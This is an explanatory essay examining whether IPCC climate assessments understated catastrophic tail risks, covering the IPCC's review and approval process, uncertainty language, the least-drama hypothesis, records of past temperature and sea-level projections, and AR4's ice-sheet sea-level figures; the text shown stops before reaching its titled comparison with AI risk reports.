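# Did Consensus Climate Assessments Understate Catastrophic Risks, and Do AI Risk Reports Do the Same?

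## How climate assessments are written and what a tail risk is

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses published climate research for governments. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and it has 195 member states. It produces a new assessment every five to seven years. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, Working Group III covers ways to cut emissions, and a Synthesis Report combines their findings. People refer to the assessments by number: AR4 (2007), AR5 (2013–14), AR6 (2021–23) and AR7, which is in preparation.

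Critics have accused the IPCC of playing down unlikely but catastrophic outcomes, partly because so many people must agree on its reports. One version of this criticism, the least-drama hypothesis, is that scientists' own professional norms lead them towards less alarming estimates. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, because governments have commissioned assessments of it from the International AI Safety Report and a UN panel on AI. To judge the criticism, readers need to know how the IPCC writes its reports and what would count as playing down a risk.

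### Writing and review

Governments first agree a report's scope and outline, and they nominate experts alongside observer organisations. The Bureau, the scientific leadership that governments elect, then selects the authors. For AR7 the IPCC appointed 664 experts, from 111 countries, out of 3,771 nominees; AR6 had 721. The experts work unpaid. Under the panel's rules, reports must be "neutral with respect to policy" (quoted in Keating 2026, a *Q&A* for Carbon Brief).

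The authors assess existing literature. They give priority to peer-reviewed work but may use government and industry reports if they check the quality themselves, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*. Outside experts comment on a first draft. Experts and governments then comment on a second draft and an early version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials will read. Each chapter has at least two Review Editors, who check that the authors have addressed the comments, and the panel later publishes every comment with its reply. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on AR6, 78,007 of them concerning Working Group I. AR7 is still at an early stage. Experts reviewed the first Working Group I draft between August and October 2026.

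This procedure does not appear to favour low numbers, since a reviewer can object that an estimate is too low as easily as that it is too high. The literature cut-off does cause a delay, because AR6 could use only papers that journals had accepted by a set date, about one to three months before the final draft. For Working Group I the date was 31 January 2021. A physical-science result accepted a month later missed that report and must wait for the next, which the IPCC in 2025 expected no earlier than mid-2028. If findings are getting steadily more worrying, this delay alone will make the reports lag behind them, just as it would if findings were getting more reassuring.

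### Approval line by line

At the end, government delegates meet the authors and go through the Summary for Policymakers sentence by sentence until the participating countries agree on it. According to the IPCC's fact sheet on approval (2024), the authors attend to keep every change consistent with the full chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without discussing them line by line. After acceptance, apart from minor editing, the authors may change the chapters only to make them consistent with the Summary.

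Delegates therefore have a great deal of power over the few dozen pages of the Summary but very little over the thousands of pages in the chapters behind it. Comparing the Summary with the chapters should show whether governments softened a finding. It won't show whether the authors softened it themselves, because the chapters will already contain the softer version.

The anthropologist Jessica O'Reilly and three colleagues studied AR6 by attending twelve authors' meetings and conducting more than 200 interviews. In *Inside the IPCC*, O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck (2024) describe delegates editing the Summary towards consensus, which sometimes makes it less clear, but they also credit the procedure with giving the text its authority. According to the journalist Ajit Niranjan, quoted in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Finland wanted AR6's last summary to name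 fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected during approval and the line was left out. The episode is evidence that one determined government can keep a sentence out. It is weak evidence about how the process treats catastrophic outcomes, because the sentence was about causes and blame.

Sometimes governments cannot agree at all. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth meeting in a row to set a timetable for the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report (AR7). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters of later publication. In December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put the timetable off until March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

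### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors express uncertainty on two separate scales. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out both, and AR6 kept them. The likelihood scale ties ordinary words to probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | at least 99% |
| Very likely | at least 90% |
| Likely | at least 66% |
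| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | at most 33% |
| Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* for the AR6 Working Group I report gives a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C for human-caused warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019. Up to a third of the probability may lie outside a likely range. If that third splits evenly, there is a one in six chance that the true value is above 1.3°C. The range doesn't show how the probability outside it is divided between the two ends, or how far it extends. These omissions matter little for warming that has already happened, but they matter a great deal to someone deciding how high to build a sea wall. In AR6, Working Group I more often used the very likely range, which leaves 10% outside.

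Confidence is a verbal grade with five levels, from very low to very high. Authors assign it by judging how much good evidence there is and how far that evidence and the experts agree. It is not a probability, so low confidence that something will happen does not mean high confidence that it won't.

The two scales are hard to use together for catastrophic risks. Authors normally attach a likelihood only to findings in which they have high or very high confidence, and Mastrandrea and colleagues told them to reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern. An outcome that nobody can model well will therefore tend to appear without a percentage, if it appears at all. Author teams had to work out for themselves how to reconcile this with advice in the same guidance to describe the tails of their distributions, with numbers where possible, because improbable outcomes can have very large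 effects.

Practice has moved somewhat towards the second instruction. In *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, Lempert and colleagues (2024), most of whom had written for the IPCC, note that AR5 contained far more low-confidence but decision-relevant statements than AR4. They also cite critics who think there is still too much focus on averages and too little on tails. Neither scale covers deep uncertainty, where experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or probabilities. For some such cases, AR6 used storylines, which are physically consistent accounts of how an outcome could come about, given without a probability.

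Readers also misinterpret assessments. The IPCC describes a survey with 10,792 responses from 24 countries, in which lay people read high-likelihood statements as less probable than intended and low-likelihood statements as more probable. So the public may think a catastrophe labelled very unlikely is more probable than the authors meant. Lay readers also tend to take a wide range as a sign that scientists don't know much, which could tempt an author to prefer a narrow one.

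### Tail risk

Tail risk is the chance of an outcome far worse than the central estimate. The tails of a probability distribution are the rare, extreme values at either end. In a fat tail, values become rarer only slowly as they become more extreme.

Two assessors of an invented hazard agree that its severity has a central estimate of 3, a 68% chance of falling between 2 and 4, and a 16% chance of exceeding 4. One uses the normal, bell-shaped curve. The other believes that, from 4 upwards, the chance of exceeding a value falls with the square of its distance from 3, so doubling the distance cuts the chance to a quarter.

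| Severity above | Normal curve | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 4% |
| 6 | 0.13% | 1.8% |
| 7 | 0.003% | 1% |

Both assessors would publish the same likely range, 2 to 4, but the second gives an outcome above 7 a probability about 300 times higher. If an outcome that bad would cost $1 trillion, the first assessor should count an expected loss of about $30 million and the second $10 billion. The economist Martin Weitzman made this point in criticizing cost–benefit studies of climate change. According to Lempert and colleagues, he argued that tail risks would dominate any such calculation, and that nobody could measure them until it was too late to avoid the consequences.

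### What "understated" can mean

Someone who says that the IPCC understated a risk may be making any of four complaints, and each needs a different test. They may mean that the central estimate was too low, that the IPCC was slow to move towards the evidence, that the published range was narrower than what specialists really believed, or that the calculation left out a process the IPCC knew about.

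People who disagree about whether a report understated a danger often also disagree about which kind of error is worse. Researchers can try hardest to avoid false alarms or to avoid missed warnings, and reducing one usually increases the other. The IPCC acknowledged in AR6 that this choice may reflect social values. Two people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a cautious report understated the danger, because one of them minds false alarms more.

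The natural way to test a central estimate is to wait and compare it with what happened. The IPCC's temperature projections have done reasonably well. AR6 found that past projections of global warming were broadly consistent with later observations, especially after accounting for differences between the greenhouse gas and other influences that modellers assumed and those that occurred. It rated this finding as having limited evidence and high agreement. The finding counts against any blanket claim that the IPCC underestimates warming.

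The absence of a catastrophe is very weak evidence about how likely it was. Suppose an assessor gives a catastrophe a 1% chance when the true chance is 10%, and it does not happen. That outcome had a 99% probability on the assessor's figure and a 90% probability on the true one, so it favours the wrong figure by a factor of 1.1. If the catastrophe did happen, it would favour the true figure by a factor of ten, but nobody should want to wait for that evidence. If the assessor's figure were correct instead, it would take 32 independent non-events of this kind to shift the odds twentyfold in its favour, and we have only one Earth to observe.

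Expert elicitation, a structured method of asking specialists for their probabilities, provides estimates of tail risks without waiting for extreme outcomes to occur. If specialists questioned individually put much more weight on those outcomes than the published range allows, then something in the process of writing the report has narrowed the range. Mastrandrea and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem, warning that groups converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggested that authors write down their own estimates before any discussion. But a gap between the report and the specialists does not establish that the specialists are right. The choice of specialists can change the result, and the comparison is fair only if both sides had roughly the same literature available.

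Searching for a missing process is more direct. Mastrandrea and colleagues also cautioned that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not fully understanding a system. To criticize a particular report on this ground, a critic has to find a process that researchers had described before the cut-off date, show that the report's estimate excluded it, and show that including it would have made the outlook worse. If its writers disclosed the omission next to the estimate, the estimate was still incomplete, but a careful reader was warned.

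### Five rises in a row

The remaining evidence is the direction of successive revisions. Unbiased authors cannot know which way the next revision will go, because if they could foresee that their successors would raise the figure, they should have raised it already. When revisions are roughly symmetric, a rise and a fall are equally likely each time, so the chance of five rises in a row is (½)⁵, or 1 in 32, about 3%. The IPCC has completed six main assessments, so no quantity can have been revised more than five times between them, and the record cannot give a more striking result than 1 in 32 for any single quantity.

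A change in an estimate counts as a revision only if it corrects the earlier figure. The estimate of warming to date rose between AR5 and AR6 mostly because the world had warmed by a further 0.19°C. Only the other 0.1°C or so, which came from better methods and data, was a revision. Selection is also a problem, because a critic who looks through 32 unrelated quantities should expect to find about one unbroken run of rises by chance.

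Shared data weaken the inference further. Successive reports rely on many of the same measurements and models, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warned that estimates can stay anchored to earlier values more than the evidence justifies. A single discovery may then shift an estimate a little in one report and more in the next. If five rises come from only two independent discoveries, the chance of the run is 1 in 4. The authors would still have been too slow to revise their estimates, but they might have been equally slow with good news, and slowness is a different fault from a dislike of alarming results. Similarly, if estimates of three quantities rise together because of one new satellite record, they count as closer to one rise than three.

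Skewed distributions cause another problem. An unbiased assessor's revisions must average out to zero, but rises and falls need not be equally common. Imagine an estimate with an 80% chance of rising by 1 at each revision and a 20% chance of falling by 4. The average change is zero, yet the chance of five rises in a row is about one in three. For a hazard with a fat tail on the bad side, the skew would usually run the other way, with frequent small falls as the worst outcomes fail to appear and an occasional large rise. If the estimate had a 20% chance of rising by 4 and an 80% chance of falling by 1, the chance of five straight rises would be about 1 in 3,000, and the chance of five straight falls would be about one in three.

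The averaging rule also holds only for means. It need not hold for medians and likely ranges, which IPCC authors often report. A median can stay the same through several reports while the chance of a catastrophe rises from 1% to 20%.

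## The claim that scientists err on the side of least drama

*Climate change prediction* gave the least-drama hypothesis its name in 2013. The paper examined the common accusation that climate scientists exaggerate and concluded that they tend to understate instead. Keynyn Brysse and Naomi Oreskes, who study the history of science, wrote it with Jessica O'Reilly, the anthropologist who later studied AR6, and Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist.

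Their argument starts from the observation that when IPCC predictions had missed, they had mostly missed on the low side. A general fear of being wrong would not produce that pattern, because it would make scientists worry just as much about guessing too low as too high. The four authors concluded that scientists fear overestimating more than underestimating, and traced this to the values of the profession. People who prize restraint, dispassion and scepticism will ask for more evidence before accepting an alarming conclusion than before accepting a dull one.

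Most of the weight rests on the record. If the misses are not one-sided, the norms of science have nothing to explain.

### The record as it stood in 2012

Brysse and colleagues reviewed comparisons of predictions with measurements that others had already published. In 2007, the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues had compared the projections in the IPCC's 2001 report with measurements. The report projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Temperature rose by 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, which was in the upper part of the projected range.

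In 2008 Roger Pielke Jr., who studies science policy, examined forecasts from further back and found more mixed results. Sea level had risen faster than two of the three earlier reports forecast, but more slowly than the median forecast in the first report, from 1990. That report had also predicted too much warming, while the next three, taken together, had got temperature about right.

Two broader reviews followed in 2009. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded that IPCC projections might have been too conservative on emissions, surface temperature and sea level. On emissions, the blog post *Climate Scientists Erring on the Side of Least Drama* (dana1981, 2013) recounts that the IPCC had relied on estimates that China's carbon dioxide emissions were growing by 3 to 4% a year, and that a later province-by-province inventory put the figure at 10 or 11%. The other review,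 *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, was an update to AR4 by an international group of scientists. It found that warming was in line with projections at 0.19°C a decade, but that sea level was rising about 80% faster than past IPCC projections, Arctic summer sea ice was shrinking faster than in any of the models behind AR4, and rain was intensifying faster than predicted in places that were already wet.

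Brysse and colleagues also pointed out that no IPCC projection up to then had accounted for the warming that the release of carbon from frozen ground would cause. Frozen ground holds about 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere.

Only three items on the list are separate misses that bear on the claim: sea level, Arctic sea ice and rainfall. The sea-level comparisons of 2007 and 2009 rest largely on the same measurements, as the four authors acknowledge. *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* also reported that the upper ocean had taken up 50% more heat than earlier calculations gave, but water expands as it warms, so this partly explains the faster sea-level rise and is not a separate miss. The permafrost omission is a gap in the projections, and nobody could yet say how much it had affected their accuracy. The emissions error concerns the growth of the Chinese economy,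 which has little to do with the professional habits of physical scientists. If misses were equally likely on either side, all three of the remaining misses would fall on the low side one time in eight, even before allowing for how the reviewers chose which quantities to examine.

The result also depends on which reports are included. Brysse and colleagues summarize the comparisons by Rahmstorf and Pielke as showing a tendency "in the most recent three assessments" towards either no bias or underestimation. That excludes the 1990 report, which overestimated both temperature and sea level.

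Brysse and colleagues' treatment of hurricanes shows how much the verdict on the hypothesis depends on how each case is scored. AR4 stated that intense tropical cyclones had likely become more active in some regions since 1970, that a human contribution was more likely than not, and that the trend would likely continue. In 2010 ten specialists with a wide spread of opinion reviewed the question. They were unsure whether past changes exceeded natural variability, and they gave a weaker forecast than the IPCC's for the most intense storms. By 2012 the IPCC had only low confidence in the human contribution. Brysse and colleagues note that the IPCC had been somewhat more forceful than the specialists, and take the small gap as a sign that it does not exaggerate. That is a fair point, but the case also ought to count as mild evidence against the least-drama hypothesis, because the IPCC went further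 than a later expert panel on an alarming topic, during a public row after Hurricane Katrina.

### The ozone hole that did not open

The hypothesis has better support for its claim about what happens to scientists who raise a false alarm. On 3 February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole like the one over Antarctica could open over the Arctic that spring. In January they had found greatly elevated levels of chlorine monoxide in the Arctic stratosphere, a sign that ozone might break down quickly once sunlight returned. Some of the key reactions in that breakdown take place on cloud particles that form only in extreme cold. Late winter was warmer than expected, the particles did not form, and no hole appeared.

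The backlash was severe. A *Washington Times* editorial accused NASA of crying wolf out of "ideological environmentalism". The *Wall Street Journal*'s reporter called the affair another blow to the agency's credibility and thought it might help those in the White House who wanted to wait. Melvyn Shapiro, a scientist at another federal agency, hinted that it was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic ozone hole did form in the winter of 2010–11, after an unusually long cold spell, and it was comparable with some of those over Antarctica.

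The 1992 episode shows scientists being penalized for a warning, not understating a risk. Critics treated the warning as a disgrace, even though the chemistry was right and NASA had said only that a hole could develop. Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists or the political left attacked scientists for too little drama. If they are right, scientists who care about their reputations have a reason to shade estimates downwards. This does not establish how many do so, or by how much.

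Brysse and O'Reilly's interviews with ozone and ice-sheet scientists between 2008 and 2011 give some hints. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, spoke of a "crying wolf principle" in scientific assessments. He suggested that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to the IPCC's second and third assessments, thought that every report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He believed this was partly because industry had vilified Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report, after it attributed warming to human activity.

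These remarks are the most direct evidence in the paper because they describe a gap between what scientists believed and what they published, but they come from two ozone specialists describing other people's private estimates. Several AR4 authors, who had themselves decided to leave faster ice flow out of the sea-level figures, said in interviews that this was the best judgement they could make at the time.

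### Five possible causes

Brysse and colleagues put restraint first among the causes. They draw on the sociologist Robert Merton, who named organised scepticism as one of the norms of science, and they add dispassion and self-control. A very large rise in sea level provokes an emotional response, and most scientists feel that emotion has no place in their work. Such restraint could affect even a scientist who works alone and faces no critics.

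A closely related idea is that dramatic claims face a higher bar. By convention, the burden of proof lies on whoever wants to change the accepted view. The paper's example is the long resistance to the theory that a meteorite impact killed the dinosaurs. Politics is an unlikely explanation for that resistance, since no industry had a stake in the debate. Many geologists disliked the theory because it was catastrophic, and one palaeontologist in the dispute wrote of a "principle of minimum astonishment". But this theory gained wide acceptance, and historians have less reason to write about dramatic theories that scientists resisted and that turned out to be wrong.

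Demanding stronger evidence for dramatic claims can be reasonable if fewer of them are true. If 5 of 100 dramatic claims are true, a test that detects 80% of true effects and wrongly passes 5% of false ones will pass about 4 true claims and 5 false ones, so a claim that passes is more likely false than true. If 50 of 100 routine claims are true, the same test will pass 40 true ones and 2 or 3 false ones. Passing the test therefore justifies much less confidence in a dramatic claim than in a routine one. Scientists who demand more of surprising results are biased only if they demand more than the rarity of true surprises justifies, and Brysse and colleagues do not try to estimate that. They make a stronger point when they note that the harm from a missed warning also matters.

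Scientists fear raising false alarms because doing so could damage their reputations. The NASA climate scientist James Hansen gave the best-known account of this fear in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007). He had testified in a lawsuit that car makers brought against California, asserting that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The car makers' lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who agreed in public. He could not name one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern among specialists in conversation and by email. Hansen called this public silence "scientific reticence". He recalled that when John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate, scientists who called the warning alarmist came across as more authoritative. After Hansen's own group published a paper in 1981 on the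 likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund the group's research.

Hansen admitted that he could not see how to prove any of this, and his colleagues might not have endorsed his figures even if they had felt free to speak. As an illustration, he assumed that the ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that the amount would double every decade, which gives about 5 m this century. On that path, the ice sheets alone would add 4 cm between 2025 and 2035, which is roughly as fast as the sea is now rising from all causes combined. Hansen did not want the IPCC to change. "Reticence is fine for IPCC", he wrote, since caution was part of what gave its conclusions their authority. He wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to produce a separate study of the ice sheets in plain language.

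In *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge*, Freudenburg and Muselli (2010) favour outside attack as the explanation. Opponents of regulation challenge alarming findings much harder than reassuring ones, so an alarming finding needs stronger evidence to survive. If this makes assessments too mild, later research should mostly find that things are worse than the assessments said. They tested this using reports of new science in four newspapers that earlier work had found to be biased against the IPCC's findings. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, they concluded that consensus reports were "more likely to understate" climate disruption than to exaggerate it. Using hostile newspapers was a sensible precaution, but editors of every leaning like stories in which things are worse than anyone thought, so a sample of news stories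 will contain too many of them.

Brysse and colleagues accept that such attacks have some effect, particularly in the United States, but doubt that they are the main cause, because IPCC authors come from all over the world and the pattern is older than many of the attacks. They think outside pressure and scientists' own instincts push in the same direction. That may well be true, but then no one can tell from a record of low predictions which of the two is at work.

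Brysse and her co-authors also reject a simpler explanation, suggested by the economist Ross Garnaut, that scientists do not like to stray far from their colleagues' average. They reply that such anchoring would produce errors in both directions. But if the first estimate of a quantity happens to be low, later estimates anchored to it will stay low for decades, and every error for that quantity will fall on the same side. To tell anchoring from a dislike of drama, a researcher would need many quantities whose first estimates were independent, and the record does not contain that many.

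### How agreement can lower an upper bound

The remaining cause is pressure within the group to agree. Oppenheimer, Oreskes and several colleagues studied it in their book *Discerning Experts* (2019), which three of them summarised in a Scientific American article, *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*. They found that scientists working on assessments feel a need to speak with one voice because they worry that officials will mistake disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing. The scientists therefore sometimes put forward only what all of them can accept. If most experts think an answer lies between 1 and 10 and a few think it could be as high as 100, the consensus becomes 1 to 10 because everyone can agree on that range.

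The size of this effect depends on the exact rule. Suppose five experts give upper bounds of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.5 m for sea level rise by 2100.

| How the group sets its upper bound | Result |
|---|---|
| The highest rise that all five accept as reachable | 0.8 m |
| The median of the five bounds | 1.2 m |
| The mean of the five bounds | 1.46 m |
| Exclude only what all five exclude | 2.5 m |

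The first and last rules both require unanimity, but their results differ by a factor of three because the first requires agreement to include a high figure and the last requires agreement to exclude one. The first rule gives 0.8 m even if no expert is timid or understates an estimate. Adding experts can lower that figure but never raise it. A sixth expert who says 4 m leaves it at 0.8 m, while one who says 0.6 m lowers it to 0.6 m.

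The same rule also excludes the most reassuring estimates. Suppose the experts' lower bounds are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m. All five then accept rises from 0.5 to 0.8 m as possible, whereas the range that at least one of them accepts runs from 0.2 to 2.5 m. Requiring agreement removes 0.3 m from the bottom and 1.7 m from the top, because the experts disagree more about the upper bound. If the long tail were on the harmless side, the same procedure would make a report more alarming. The consensus effect is therefore different from a preference for undramatic answers, although both have the same effect on a report when the bad outcomes are the ones in dispute.

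The IPCC does not require every author to accept every bound, and its guidance on uncertainty asks authors to give the tails of distributions where they can, so the arithmetic shows the extreme case. The book describes something close to it in AR4's treatment of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Some experts thought the ice sheet's disintegration was far off, some thought it might be closer, and others would not give a short-term estimate. They could agree that it would probably disintegrate in the long run, and they reported that.

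The book also says there is no reason to doubt that assessments "accurately reflect the views of their expert communities", which is in tension with its other findings. If so, any bias is already present in the experts, and the drive for consensus adds little. If consensus does lower the numbers, assessments should be lower than the estimates scientists publish on their own.

In *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections*, Garner, Weiss and colleagues (2018) collected 74 studies that projected global sea level to the end of the century. Most upper estimates for high emissions exceeded the upper figures in IPCC reports. They suggest that consensus may be one reason, but they list others. The models AR5 weighted most heavily may respond too little to warming ice sheets. The upper figures also often measure different things, because AR5's likely range stops at about the 83rd percentile,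 while their database uses the 95th wherever a study gives one.

For the highest emissions, AR5 gave a likely range of 0.52 to 0.98 m of sea-level rise. If the distribution behind it were a bell curve, its 95th percentile would be about 1.15 m, so a study that agreed perfectly with AR5 could report an upper figure 17 cm higher just by using that percentile. But upper projections published since 2013 run as high as 2.54 m, which is too far above AR5's range for a change of percentile on such a narrow curve to explain. Individual studies therefore do contain worse outcomes than the IPCC's headline range. We can't tell from the database whether this is because IPCC authors had to agree with each other or because they trusted some methods more than others.

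### Temperature and sea level checked again

By 2020, researchers had a much longer temperature record. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten were consistent with observations, four were too warm and three were too cool.

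A projection can fail because its physics is wrong or because its author guessed wrongly how much people would emit. To separate the two, the researchers calculated how much warming occurred per unit of forcing in each model and in the real world. Forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate system. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Two of the other three showed too much warming for their forcing, and one showed too little.

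Some famous projections overestimated warming because of errors about emissions. The middle scenario in Hansen's 1988 paper, which he had called perhaps the most plausible, overestimated warming by about 54%. Much of that error arose because he expected more methane and halocarbons to enter the atmosphere than actually did. The IPCC's 1990 report projected that forcing would grow 55% faster than it actually did.

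Hausfather and colleagues found no evidence that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming. The 17 projections they evaluated are not independent, and two of the seven misses were scenarios that Hansen had designed as a high and a low extreme. Of the other five misses, three were too warm and two too cool, which is still close to even.

This fits poorly with the idea that scientists generally avoid drama. In the early 1970s many people thought that the world had been cooling, so steady warming was the dramatic forecast, yet modellers published it. Defenders of the hypothesis could answer that a dislike of drama matters only where limited evidence leaves room for judgement, as it did with ice. That seems plausible, but it is a narrower claim than one about the core values of science. Defenders could also point out that the temperature check concerns central estimates,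 not tails.

Sea level was the clearest underestimate in the 2013 paper, but it too looks different over a longer period. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf tested the IPCC's 1996 report against three decades of satellite measurements. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the report projected a rise of almost 8 cm, and the sea rose by 9 cm. The report underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by about 1 cm. It therefore gave harbour planners a good forecast of the total rise, even though it seriously understated the contribution from ice.

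Newer projections may not understate sea-level rise. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo found good agreement between the two over 96% of the ocean's area. The projected rise from added water, mostly melted ice, tended to be larger than the observed rise from that source.

The IPCC's successive figures do not show a steady climb either. In the database that Garner and colleagues compiled, the top of the projected range for this century fell from 1.1 m in the 1990 report to 0.94 m in 1996, 0.88 m in 2001 and 0.59 m in AR4, then rose to 0.82 m in AR5. The definition of the range changed over time, so the sequence is a rough guide at best, but if the IPCC had started low and slowly accepted bad news, the figures would have risen over the first four reports.

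### Scientists who reject the charge

In November 2019 the *New York Times* ran an opinion piece by Eugene Linden, "How Scientists Got Climate Change So Wrong", which cited the *Scientific American* article on underestimation. Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* collected researchers' reactions, most of which were critical. Alexis Berg of Harvard pointed out that the world had warmed about as fast as scientists had projected since the 1980s, and that the 1990 report, which Linden said had predicted a "stately pace", had in fact forecast 0.3°C of warming a decade. Amber Kerr of the University of California, Davis, thought Linden had picked the predictions that turned out too low and ignored those that were right or too high.

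A few of them, Berg included, made an exception for polar ice, which they explained by ignorance rather than timidity. Lauren Simkins of the University of Virginia wrote that the projections "are not intentionally underestimated" and that researchers were still discovering processes that matter. This explanation fits the record at least as well as the least-drama hypothesis does. The processes missing from the early ice-sheet models were largely ways for ice to reach the sea faster, so omitting them would tend to make projections too low, whatever the scientists' temperament.

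However, Berg's account also gives some support to the claim that scientists err on the side of least drama. Berg wrote that scientists knew very little about the ice sheets at the time, "and thus predictions were very cautious". But knowing little justifies publishing a wide range, not a low one. If glaciologists chose a low range because a low number felt safer, they were doing what Brysse and colleagues describe, and their lack of knowledge gave them the opportunity rather than the reason.

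The fear of crying wolf also has a basis beyond the 1992 episode. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts*, collected 79 predictions of climate-caused apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed, and all 48 had failed. On average, forecasters before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away, and those after 2000 put it 21 years away. Scientists mentioned some uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while other people did so in fewer than half of theirs. The forecasts that left uncertainty out were easier to find on the web.

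The 48 failures out of 48 were almost inevitable because, as Rode observes, people can only observe a truly apocalyptic forecast when it fails. The collection consists of statements by individuals, including the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the then Prince Charles, so it has no bearing on whether an IPCC range was too low. It does show that some scientists are willing to make dramatic claims. It also gives assessment authors a legitimate reason for caution, since the public may not distinguish a failed prophecy from a careful estimate of a small risk.

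An essay in Asterisk makes nearly the opposite complaint from Oreskes and her co-authors. It says that advocates and some scientists stopped talking about uncertain future risks because the uncertainty seemed to weaken the case for action, and instead claimed too much certainty about present disasters. It names Oreskes among those responsible. But the essay's example of sober practice is the IPCC, which in AR6 did not detect a global increase in hurricanes, droughts or floods. Both complaints could therefore be right, since campaigners could be overstating the damage from this year's storms while the IPCC understates how much an ice sheet might raise sea levels by 2100.

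## Ice sheets and sea level from 2007 to 2019

Even researchers who reject the general charge of understatement tend to make an exception for polar ice. Greenland holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 7 m, and West Antarctica enough for about another 5 m. Researchers disagree about how much of this ice could reach the ocean by 2100, and much of the disagreement goes back to how one table in AR4 was filled in.

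### How an ice sheet loses ice

An ice sheet gains mass from snowfall and loses it when warm air melts the surface and when glaciers carry ice to the sea. Models calculate snowfall and surface melting fairly well. Most of Antarctica is so cold that warming brings more snow without much melting, so these two processes alone would add ice to the continent and lower sea level slightly.

Flow is much harder to predict. Where a glacier meets the ocean, it often feeds an ice shelf, a floating slab that catches on islands and underwater rocks and holds back the ice behind it. Losing a shelf barely changes sea level directly because the shelf is already floating, but the glacier behind it can then speed up. In early 2002 a large part of the Larsen B shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up within five weeks, and the glaciers behind it accelerated. Meltwater that trickles down through cracks can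 also lubricate the base of the ice.

West Antarctica is especially worrying because much of its ice rests on rock far below sea level that in many places slopes down towards the interior. If warm seawater melts the ice at the point where it begins to float, that point moves inland into deeper water, where the ice is thicker. Thicker ice flows out faster, which causes further retreat. Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability, and once it starts it could continue without any more warming. A more disputed idea, marine ice cliff instability, is that losing a floating ice shelf could expose an ice cliff too tall to support its own weight, which would collapse and expose another.

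Ice sheet loss would continue beyond 2100. Brysse and colleagues describe a rapid disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet as raising sea level by 3 to 6 m over a few centuries to a few millennia. Coastal planners today need to know how much of that rise could occur in the first few decades.

### How AR4 arrived at 0.59 m

Before AR4, the IPCC had grown more confident that West Antarctica would not disintegrate rapidly within a century, calling this unlikely in 1990 and very unlikely in 2001. Satellites then showed glaciers in Greenland, West Antarctica and the Antarctic Peninsula changing much faster than the models could reproduce. The IPCC (2007) acknowledged in AR4 that this reopened the question. Some specialists thought the changes were a decade of noise in a system that moves over millennia, but many others changed their minds about the West Antarctic ice sheet.

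According to Brysse and colleagues, the AR4 authors had at least four options. They could have used the existing ice-sheet models and warned readers about their faults. They could have published several rough estimates side by side and discussed how reliable each was, but the literature on such estimates was new and not yet peer reviewed. They considered presenting their figures as a probable lower bound. In the end they added up the contributions they could calculate and assumed that ice flow would continue as it was.

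To do this, they took Antarctica's whole contribution to sea level between 1993 and 2003 and half of Greenland's, which gave 0.32 mm a year, and held that rate constant. It comes to about 3.5 cm over the century. The chapter on projections in IPCC (2007) gives these figures for the scenario with the highest emissions, measured from 1980–1999 to 2090–2099:

| Contribution | Range of model results (m) |
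|---|---|
| Expansion of warming seawater | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| Glaciers and small ice caps | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Greenland, surface melting less snowfall | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Antarctica, surface melting less snowfall | −0.14 to −0.03 |
| Total, with ice flow held constant | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Further rise if ice flow grows with temperature (not in the total) | −0.01 to 0.17 |

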